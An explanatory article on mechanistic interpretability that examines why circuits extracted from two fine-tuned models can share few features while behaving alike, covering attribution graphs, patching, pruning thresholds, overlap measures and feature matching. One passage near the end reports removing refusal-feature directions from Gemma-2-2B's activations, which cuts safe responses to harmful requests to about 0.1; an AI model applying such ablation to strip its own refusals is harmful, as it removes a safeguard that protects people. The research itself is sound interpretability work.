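# Comparing circuits across fine-tuned models: why feature overlap can be low when behaviour matches

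## What does it mean to compare the circuits of two fine-tuned models?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the calculations inside it. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence about a state capital. Developers often fine-tune one model into several by training it further on different data or with different methods, and two of the resulting models can give the same answers to the same questions. To find out whether they also reach those answers in the same way, researchers extract a circuit from each and count the parts that the two circuits share. The count can be low for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with how the models work.

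### Transformers and fine-tuning

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has heads that run in parallel and move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP block works on each position separately. An activation is any internal vector the model computes along the way.

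*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the blocks as communicating through a residual stream. Each block reads the current vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier blocks have written. After the last layer, unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and normalisation turns these scores into next-token probabilities. Because the blocks only add, a researcher can remove or replace one block's contribution and leave the rest of the sum alone. The sum does not record which block supplied which part, so a later block can receive the same information from a different source and compute the same result.

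A model's weights are the numbers that fix what each block computes. Pretraining sets them on a very large body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them on a smaller one. Full fine-tuning retrains every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a Bayesian variant of the method, a matrix $\theta_0$ that used to turn an input $x$ into $\theta_0 x$ now gives

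$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x.$$

Here $\theta_A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is small, and $\theta_B$ expands these back to full size. With $r = 8$ and a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers for GPT-3. After training, the developer adds $\theta_B \theta_A$ to $\theta_0$, which merges the correction into the ordinary weights.

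A fine-tuned model keeps the architecture of its base, so the fifth head of layer 12 in one version has an obvious counterpart in the other. The weights inside the two heads differ, and how they differ depends on the training method. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA introduces strong new directions into the weight matrices ("intruder dimensions"), while full fine-tuning makes smaller changes to existing directions. Even so, models that share a base allow a cleaner comparison than unrelated models. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) paired each further-trained model with its own base so that size, starting weights and architecture would be less likely to explain their results.

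### Features and circuits

Heads and MLP blocks are easy to match across versions but hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) points out that each plays many unrelated roles. Single neurons inside an MLP block are little easier to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so it has to spread the properties across shared neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes the usual working assumption that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of many directions, with only a few nonzero weights on any given input. Each direction, called a feature, is assumed to represent one property, such as "is written in French".

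Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to estimate them. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that receives the same input as an MLP block and learns to reproduce the block's output while keeping only a few of its own units active. Each unit is a candidate feature, which researchers label by reading passages of text on which it is active. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders lets researchers trace how one feature affects the next. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model was a variant whose features can write to several layers. With this dictionary in place of the MLP blocks, the model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. For a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they warn that the two models may still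 use different mechanisms.

Kong and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that connects the input to the unembedding and is sufficient for the behaviour being studied. Its nodes can be attention heads and MLP blocks, or features. When the nodes are features, researchers usually start from an attribution graph, which records, for one prompt, the estimated effect of each active feature on later features and on the output.

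In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed such a graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut that skips this two-step reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features to test the graph against the model, the Texas features weakened and those for naming a capital changed little. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

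Activation patching is a more general experiment of this kind. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the first, the researcher runs a clean prompt, such as the one about Dallas, and stores the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, which differs only in replacing Dallas with Oakland. In the third, the researcher runs the Oakland prompt again but overwrites one chosen activation with its stored Dallas value. If the answer moves from "Sacramento" towards "Austin", that activation carried information that separates the two prompts. Researchers often measure this shift with the logit difference, which is the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento", rescaled so that the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1.

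Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which are necessary for the answer. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, so each looks unnecessary. Patching also detects only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the prompts. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so patching misses the features that register this request.

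Researchers also use noising to test a whole circuit. They overwrite everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run, and 2 when only the circuit keeps its clean activations. Faithfulness is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. A high value means that the chosen parts suffice, but a smaller set might also suffice, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

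The circuits that people interpret are not always very faithful either. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, a small open model, in which circuits of roughly 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The circuits that Marks and colleagues then interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21.

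A researcher can compare two models by selecting a circuit in one and measuring its faithfulness in the other (circuit transfer), or by copying an activation from one into the other (cross-model patching). *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, reports both faithfulness and Jaccard overlap, the number of items two circuits share divided by the number found in either. A pair of circuits can have low overlap and high faithfulness because overlap measures only which parts the circuits share, while faithfulness measures what each circuit's parts do to the output.

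### Versions A and B

Suppose one base model is fine-tuned twice, producing models A and B. Both complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but the features credited with the answer barely overlap. In A, features for Dallas lead to a feature for Texas, which together with the request for a capital leads to "Austin".

B may also go through Texas but use other features for that step, perhaps in other layers. This is reorganisation, in which the steps stay the same but the parts that carry them out change. Alternatively, B may link Dallas directly to Austin, which is a different mechanism because the steps differ. The distinction matters in practice because a route through the state can work for any city whose state the model knows, whereas a direct link from Dallas to Austin doesn't help with Lubbock.

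Claude 3.5 Haiku used both the two-step route and the shortcut at once, and fine-tuning could change how much each contributes without removing either. That would also count as reorganisation, because the steps would stay the same and only their relative weights would change. The mechanism for this prompt would count as different, rather than reorganised, only if the Texas step no longer contributed to B's answer.

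### When do two models behave alike?

In the weakest sense, two models' behaviour matches when they give the same top answer to a prompt, even if model A gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it only 0.6.

Two models can have equal accuracy on a test set and still fail on different prompts. If each gets 90 of 100 prompts right and they have no failures in common, one is right and the other wrong on 20 prompts. Kong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-Base-7B, which is derived from it, on picking the right name in a short narrative. Qwen scored 95.6% and Dream 90.2%, and both were right on 86.1% of the prompts. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, they scored 23.6% and 47.7%, and both were right on 20.3%. For each circuit comparison, the researchers used 500 prompts that both models had answered correctly, so the models agreed on every prompt. They acknowledge that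 the results therefore describe only successful computation on those prompts, not failures or the task as a whole.

A stricter comparison looks at the whole distribution of output probabilities. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_A \,\|\, P_B) = \sum_t P_A(t)\,\ln\frac{P_A(t)}{P_B(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If "Austin" and "Houston" were the only candidates, and A gave them 0.9 and 0.1 while B gave them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.23. Taken in the other direction, from B to A, it would be about 0.31, so a comparison has to state the direction as well. A small average over many prompts means that the models agree on more than the winning token.

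All of these checks may still cover only familiar inputs. The strictest kind of match also requires the models to agree on inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data or test set, where two models with equal test accuracy may behave differently. Work on LoRA gives some reason not to infer this agreement from equal accuracy. *LoRA* reported quality on par with or better than full fine-tuning on several models, yet *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* observed behavioural differences between the two methods.

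Anyone comparing circuits has to state how they checked that the models' behaviour matches, and on which prompts, because this affects what a difference in circuits would mean. If B gives "Austin" a much lower probability than A does, the two already behave differently, so some internal difference is expected. If instead the KL divergence between their outputs stays near zero over thousands of varied prompts, including cities absent from the fine-tuning data, a wholly different mechanism in B is still possible but less plausible, because it would have to reproduce A's mistakes and its spread of probabilities as well as its correct answers.

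### The inference from low overlap

The reasoning at issue has a simple form:

1. A and B behave alike on a stated set of inputs.
2. The circuits extracted from A and B share few features.
3. Therefore A and B work differently.

Kong and colleagues make a cautious version of the argument, comparing connections between components instead of features. They write that low overlap "suggests that diffusion post-training recruits different computational routes". They also support their case with an analysis of depth and experiments that disable selected parts. Nearly all the support for the argument's conclusion comes from its second premise. The first premise mainly makes the conclusion interesting.

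That second premise describes two extracted lists, so further premises are needed to connect it to the models. One is that the lists differ by more than the extraction procedure would produce by itself. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports an overlap of only 0.78 to 0.80 between circuits extracted repeatedly from one unchanged model. Another is that the comparison correctly identifies which features are the same. If A's Texas feature and B's Texas feature appear under different entries in two dictionaries, a count of shared entries misses the match, and the overlap falls even though both models have the feature.

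The argument also assumes that one way of working shows up as only one circuit. This is doubtful even within a single model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits from different groups of inputs overlap less than circuits from the same group. The assumption is more doubtful between two models, and there the conclusion also depends on what "work differently" means. Reorganisation is enough to make the conclusion true if the phrase covers any change in the parts used, but if it means that the steps differ, the conclusion can be false while both premises hold. For example, a version B that reaches Austin through its own Texas features shares few features with A but takes the same two steps.

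## How is the feature overlap of two attribution graphs calculated?

The overlap in the argument's second premise is usually a Jaccard overlap. In symbols, with $S_A$ for the set of features in model A's circuit and $S_B$ for the set in model B's, it is

$$J = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}.$$

Producing the two feature sets takes several steps, and most of them involve a choice that can change $J$ even when both models stay the same.

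### Building the two graphs

The researcher runs both models on the same prompt and picks an output to explain, such as the logit for "Austin". An attribution graph covers only what affects this target, so the target has to be the same in both models. Different targets can give different graphs even within one model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs of the small model Gemma-2-2B for each prompt, one for the next token and one for the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. The two graphs had a common core, but each also had many nodes of its own. For the toxicity probe, disabling the nodes found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Disabling those found only in the next-token graph changed the token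 every time and left the score at about 102.

Two models can have different targets even when the same rule selects them. By default, the open-source library in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) targets the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Model A, which gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9, might need two tokens to reach 95%, while model B, which gives it 0.6, might need six. Specifying the same target token for both models avoids this difference.

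The library also accepts the difference between two logits as a target, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento". A feature that raises every capital equally adds to the "Austin" logit but cancels out of the difference. Such general features can take up much of a graph. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they haven't yet produced. Features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", affected the choice but carried only a small share of the influence. They suggest that much of the rest probably ran through features that promote both articles.

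With the target fixed, the researcher replaces each MLP block with its transcoder. The correction terms that make the outputs match on this prompt enter the graph as error nodes, each holding the difference between a block's output and its transcoder's. The next step is to freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to earlier positions, and the divisors that the model uses to normalise its activations. Both stay at the values they had on this prompt. Every remaining path from one feature to the next then consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ has an exact value,

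$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} M\, r_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it writes into the residual stream, $M$ is the fixed map that the frozen heads and the residual stream apply between $s$ and $t$, and $r_t$ is the vector $t$ uses to read its input. If a Dallas feature has activation 2 and the rest of the product is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to the input of the Texas feature. If the dictionary's features write to several layers, the edge is a sum of such terms.

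Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and found that the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which their method doesn't cover. If fine-tuning changed what determines where B's heads attend, the features responsible could be missing from both graphs, and $J$ would be unaffected.

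Error nodes have no incoming edges and no readable meaning, only a layer and a position. A's error node would therefore match B's at the same layer and position even if the two errors had nothing in common, which is a good reason to leave error nodes out of $S_A$ and $S_B$. But they can account for much of the computation. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", with "telephone" as the target, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens when they used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers. The other 39% came from error nodes. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, the input tokens accounted for only 37%, so an overlap that excluded error nodes would omit most of the influence on the output.

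### From edges to influence

An edge gives only the direct effect of one node on another, whereas a Dallas feature may matter mostly through the Texas feature it activates. To include indirect effects, the researcher takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The results go into a matrix $N$, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. $N^2$ then holds the strength of all two-step paths, $N^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

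$$T = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards through the model. A node's influence is its entry in the row of $T$ that belongs to the target. If there are several target tokens, the researcher averages their rows, weighted by probability.

Suppose the "Austin" logit gets 50% of its input from a Texas feature, 30% from a feature for naming a capital and 20% directly from a Dallas feature. The Texas feature gets 80% of its input from the Dallas feature and 20% from an error node. The Dallas feature's influence is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which makes it the most influential of the four nodes even though its direct edge to the answer is the weakest. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.5, the capital feature 0.3 and the error node 0.1. These add up to 1.5 because a path counts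 once for every node on it, so researchers usually divide each influence by the sum to get the node's share.

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence by disabling every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges or the feature's activation did. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of disabling the first. That is high enough to rank features roughly, but features near the cut-off could easily end up on the wrong side of it.

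The influence calculation uses absolute values, so a feature that raises "Austin" in A and lowers it in B can appear in both sets and count as a match.

### Where to cut

Around a hundred features are active at each token position in the dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues, so a graph needs pruning before anyone can read it. The usual method ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence. Hanna and Ameisen set this share at 80%, as do Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*.

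The threshold has a large effect on the size of the result. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 137 at 90%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. Since the shared features can't outnumber the smaller set, and the union can't be smaller than the larger set,

$$J \le \frac{\min(|S_A|, |S_B|)}{\max(|S_A|, |S_B|)}.$$

The largest and smallest of these graphs therefore have an overlap of at most 27/236, or 0.11, although they describe the same model on the same prompt.

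Using the same threshold for both models doesn't remove the problem, because influence may be more concentrated in one of them. If covering 80% of the influence takes 50 features in A and 200 in B, $J$ is at most 0.25, even when B's set includes all of A's features. Error nodes can produce the same imbalance because they are ranked along with the features. If B's transcoders fit badly, its error nodes account for more of the 80%, so fewer features are included.

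The alternative is to take the same number of features, $k$, from each model. This removes the cap but distorts the sets in another way. With $k$ = 50, B's set would leave out much of what matters, and with $k$ = 200, A's set would include many features that hardly matter.

The wording of a threshold rule can change which features a small graph keeps. In the Dallas example, the shares are 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.07. The published pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes while the running total is at most 80%, so only the Dallas and Texas features remain. Hanna and Ameisen describe taking the fewest nodes that reach 80%, which also includes the capital feature.

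### Positions, groups and prompts

A node in an attribution graph is one feature at one token position. A researcher can compare nodes directly or first merge the positions by adding up each feature's influence over the whole prompt. Suppose A's circuit has a Texas feature at both "Dallas" and "is", while B's has it only at "is". Comparing nodes gives a $J$ of 0.5, and merging gives 1. Merging can also lower the overlap. If the two models share one feature at three positions, and each also has one node for a feature the other lacks, $J$ is 3/5 for nodes and 1/3 for merged features. Keeping positions makes sense if the researcher wants to know where in the prompt a step happens. Merging is simpler if the comparison combines prompts of different lengths, because their positions don't line up.

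Several features in a graph may also do the same job. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only its first letter mattered. If A relied on one of these features and B on another, the difference would lower $J$. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features into a "supernode" by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. Any grouping requires a judgement about which features count as the same, and a looser standard will raise the overlap.

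The type of transcoder affects how many times a repeated step is counted. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1. If two models both carry a representation of Copenhagen through their layers, this could add many matches with per-layer transcoders but only a few with a cross-layer transcoder.

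Most claims about circuits concern a task, so researchers also have to combine prompts. They can calculate $J$ for each prompt and take the average, or pool each model's features over all prompts and calculate it once. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose A uses features 1 and 2 on a prompt about Dallas and features 1 and 3 on one about Oakland, while B uses 1 and 3 for Dallas and 1 and 2 for Oakland. $J$ is 1/3 on each prompt, but the pooled sets are identical, so their $J$ is 1. Pooling shows that the models use the same features for the task, but not that they use some of them on different prompts.

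Changing the prompts can lower the overlap even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on different variants of the same task, using the top 5% of connections between components. The mean overlap was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. Using slightly different prompts for A and B could therefore be enough to produce a low $J$.

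### Ten features in each model

Suppose pruning leaves ten features in each model's graph, and four features appear in both graphs, assuming for now that we can recognise the same feature in both models. The features have the following shares of influence.

| Feature | Share in A | Share in B | Smaller share | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
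| 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Six features only in A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Six features only in B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

There are 16 different features in all, so $J$ is 4/16, or 0.25. A reader might take this to mean that the models share a quarter of their features, but each shares four of its ten. For two sets of equal size $n$ with $c$ features in common, the shared fraction is $c/n$ and $J$ is $c/(2n - c)$, which gives

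$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{2J}{1 + J}.$$

Published numbers fit this formula. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* compares equal-sized circuits from base and instruction-tuned models and reports a $J$ of 0.47 to 0.49 and a shared fraction of 0.64 to 0.66. A $J$ just under one half therefore means that the circuits share almost two thirds of their connections.

Both measures give every feature the same weight, although the four shared features carry 75% of the influence in each model. Weighted Jaccard takes this into account. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ as the shares of feature $i$ in A and B,

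$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i, q_i)} = \frac{0.70}{1.30} \approx 0.54.$$

This is more than twice the value of plain $J$. The two models share most of the important features but differ in many minor ones, and plain $J$ mainly reflects these minor differences.

Weighted Jaccard can also hide differences. If one feature that promotes "Austin" had 70% of the influence in both models, and none of the other nine matched, $J_w$ would again be 0.54, but plain $J$ would be 1/19, or about 0.05. Two models that give the same answer could easily share a strong feature for that answer while differing in everything that leads up to it, so it helps to report both values. The weighted version also depends on reliable influence scores, whereas plain $J$ uses them only to decide which features to include.

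In this example, $J$ also depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the six unshared features in each model have equal influence, about 0.04 each. If the researcher keeps only the top four features, both models give the same set and $J$ is 1. Reaching 80% of the influence takes six features from each model, and $J$ falls to 4/8, or 0.5. With all ten features, $J$ is 0.25.

In other cases, $J$ rises as the threshold loosens. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) applied cumulative thresholds to input words instead of internal features. It compared the words that mattered most for predicting the next word with those that mattered most for matching recorded brain activity. The overlap was only 0.1 to 0.2 for words making up the top 10% of attribution, and it grew steadily as the threshold increased to include more words. $J$ at one threshold is therefore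 weak evidence of whether two models share their most important features, and a curve over several thresholds is more informative.

Containment is the share of one model's features that the other also has, $|S_A \cap S_B| / |S_A|$. In the ten-feature example it is 0.4 in both directions. It is most useful when the sets differ in size. If all 50 of A's features are among B's 200, $J$ is only 0.25. A's containment in B is 1 and B's in A is 0.25, which shows that B uses all of A's features and others. But high containment in a very large set is weak evidence, because a large enough set will include almost anything.

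Rank correlation measures how similarly two models order features by importance. Among the four shared features, only the last two swap places between A and B, so Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8. This calculation excludes the twelve features that the models don't share, and the result would be the same if the shared features accounted for 5% of the influence in B instead of 75%. If the researcher includes all 16 features, scoring a feature as zero in a model that lacks it, the correlation drops to about 0.29. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which features were included.

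### Circuits made of connections

Much of the evidence on circuit overlap concerns edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, which are easier to match between two versions of a model than features are.

A researcher could test each edge by patching it and measuring the change in the output, but even GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 32,491 edges, and each would need its own run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's effect from gradients. A gradient measures how strongly a small change in one quantity affects another. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, EAP multiplies the difference between $u$'s output on the corrupted and clean prompts by the gradient of a loss, such as the negative logit difference, with respect to $v$'s input.

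This estimate fails when the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt but the loss changes steeply a little further away. Their improved method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of those prompts, $L$ is the loss, and $\nabla_v$ is its gradient with respect to $v$'s input. Five interpolation points were enough in tests. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, or builds the circuit by a greedy search, and removes components that no longer connect to the rest. Removing them can leave circuits with different sizes again. On a grammar task, circuits of 1,000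 edges shrank to 807 with EAP and 916 with EAP-IG.

Edge overlap tends to be lower than component overlap, since two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied two gradient-based methods to the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same ten prompt pairs. The two circuits had a $J$ of 0.55 for components and 0.31 for edges. Each had an edge overlap of only 0.03 with the circuit from ACDC, a method that removes edges step by step. Since the model was the same, these differences come entirely from the methods. A $J$ of 0.3 for edges is therefore not comparable with a $J$ of 0.3 for components or features, and the overlap between two models' circuits is meaningful only if both were extracted with the same method.

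Hanna and colleagues also found that rank correlation can favour the wrong method. Over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the ranking from actual patching than EAP-IG's was, although EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful. Most edges hardly matter, so the correlation mainly reflected the order of unimportant ones. Among roughly the top 50 edges, EAP-IG agreed better with patching than EAP did.

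Hanna and colleagues then tested how well overlap predicts whether a circuit found on one task works on another in the same model. The correlation was strong, at 0.86 for component overlap, but moderate overlaps were not reliable predictors. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category, such as gems for diamonds, had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. This difference is probably because the category circuit was much larger, but $J$ can't reflect it because $J$ is the same in both directions. Hanna and colleagues suggest a measure that takes each edge's importance into account, and they encourage researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits so that others can calculate it.

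## When do two models have the same feature?

To count shared features, we need a rule for deciding when a feature in model A is the same as a feature in model B. We assumed such a rule in the ten-feature example. Researchers can use one dictionary for both models, train a dictionary for each and match their features, train one dictionary on both models together, or model only what fine-tuning changed. Any of these methods can overstate or understate the overlap.

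Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a sparse dictionary that, unlike a transcoder, reconstructs its own input. In both, each feature has an encoder vector for reading the input and a decoder vector that it writes to the output.

### One dictionary for both models

If both graphs use a dictionary trained on the base model, feature 4,071 in A is feature 4,071 in B, so no matching is needed. But the dictionary has to fit both models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, applied SAEs trained on the residual stream of base models to chat models, which are fine-tuned for conversation. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE preserved the chat model's next-token predictions almost as well as an SAE trained on the chat model itself. It failed on Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the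 weights unusually strongly. It also failed on extremely large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total, many of them at the first token. For Mistral, training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed the failure on large activations, whereas training a new SAE took 800 million tokens. But further training can also change the features, so a shared number no longer guarantees a match.

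*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) reports a similar test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The variance that the base SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to conversations, and by another 2–3% when the chat model also replaced the base model. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text and not from fine-tuning.

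They explain this by feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. To test this, they ran the same text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular). These tokens made up 13–17% of the total. On them, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured part of what had changed. The sets of active features for the two activations had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5.

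Galichin and colleagues attribute this low overlap to drift rather than poor fit, because the SAEs fit the chat models nearly as well as the base models. However, they averaged the fit over all tokens but measured the overlap on the tokens where the models differ most, and the fit could be worse on those tokens.

Their experiment on refusals is stronger evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, they ranked features by how much more they activate on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The top 64 features in the base model and in the chat model had only five in common, giving a $J$ of 5/123, or 0.04. They then combined each set into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat model's direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while removing the base model's direction reduced it only to about 0.7. The very low $J$ here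 reflects a real change in which features matter, but the two models also behave differently, since the base model doesn't refuse.

A shared transcoder has a further problem that a shared SAE doesn't have. It stands in for an MLP block's computation, and fine-tuning changes that computation. If $T$ is the base model's transcoder and $x$ is the input to the block in B, the error node holds

$$\mathrm{MLP}_B(x) - T(x) = \big[\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) - T(x)\big] + \big[\mathrm{MLP}_B(x) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)\big].$$

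The first bracket is the transcoder's error on the base model. The second is everything that fine-tuning changed in the block. All of that change goes into the error node, because the features of $T$ are the same as before and respond only to changes that reach $x$ from earlier layers. If a researcher leaves error nodes out of the comparison, the overlap between A and B may therefore be high partly because the changed computation is missing from both sets. Reporting the error nodes' share of influence next to $J$ would show how serious this problem is.

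### Two dictionaries and a matching rule

Training a separate dictionary on each model gives a better fit, but the features are numbered arbitrarily, so the researcher has to match them. The usual method is to compare their vectors and accept a pair if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This works across two fine-tuned versions only because both inherit roughly the same directions from their base model. The threshold is also fairly loose, since 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

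Another method is to run both models on the same text and match features that are active on the same tokens. This doesn't depend on shared directions, but it can fail under feature drift, when a feature keeps its direction but starts to activate in new contexts. It can also match features for different topics that occur together, such as Dallas and Texas.

Even two dictionaries trained on the same unchanged model may not match well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and maximises the average similarity of the pairs. They counted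 a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for a larger SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. By the formula that links the shared fraction to $J$, these are overlaps of 0.27 and 0.18.

Agreement between dictionaries was lower when they were larger or allowed more features to be active at once, and higher when they were trained for longer. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which penalises the size of activations, than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

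A clear label doesn't show that a feature will reappear. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the algorithm paired it with a feature for characters embedded in longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10. More troubling, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

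Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Their test was easier than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder vectors, and they also used a different model and dictionary size.

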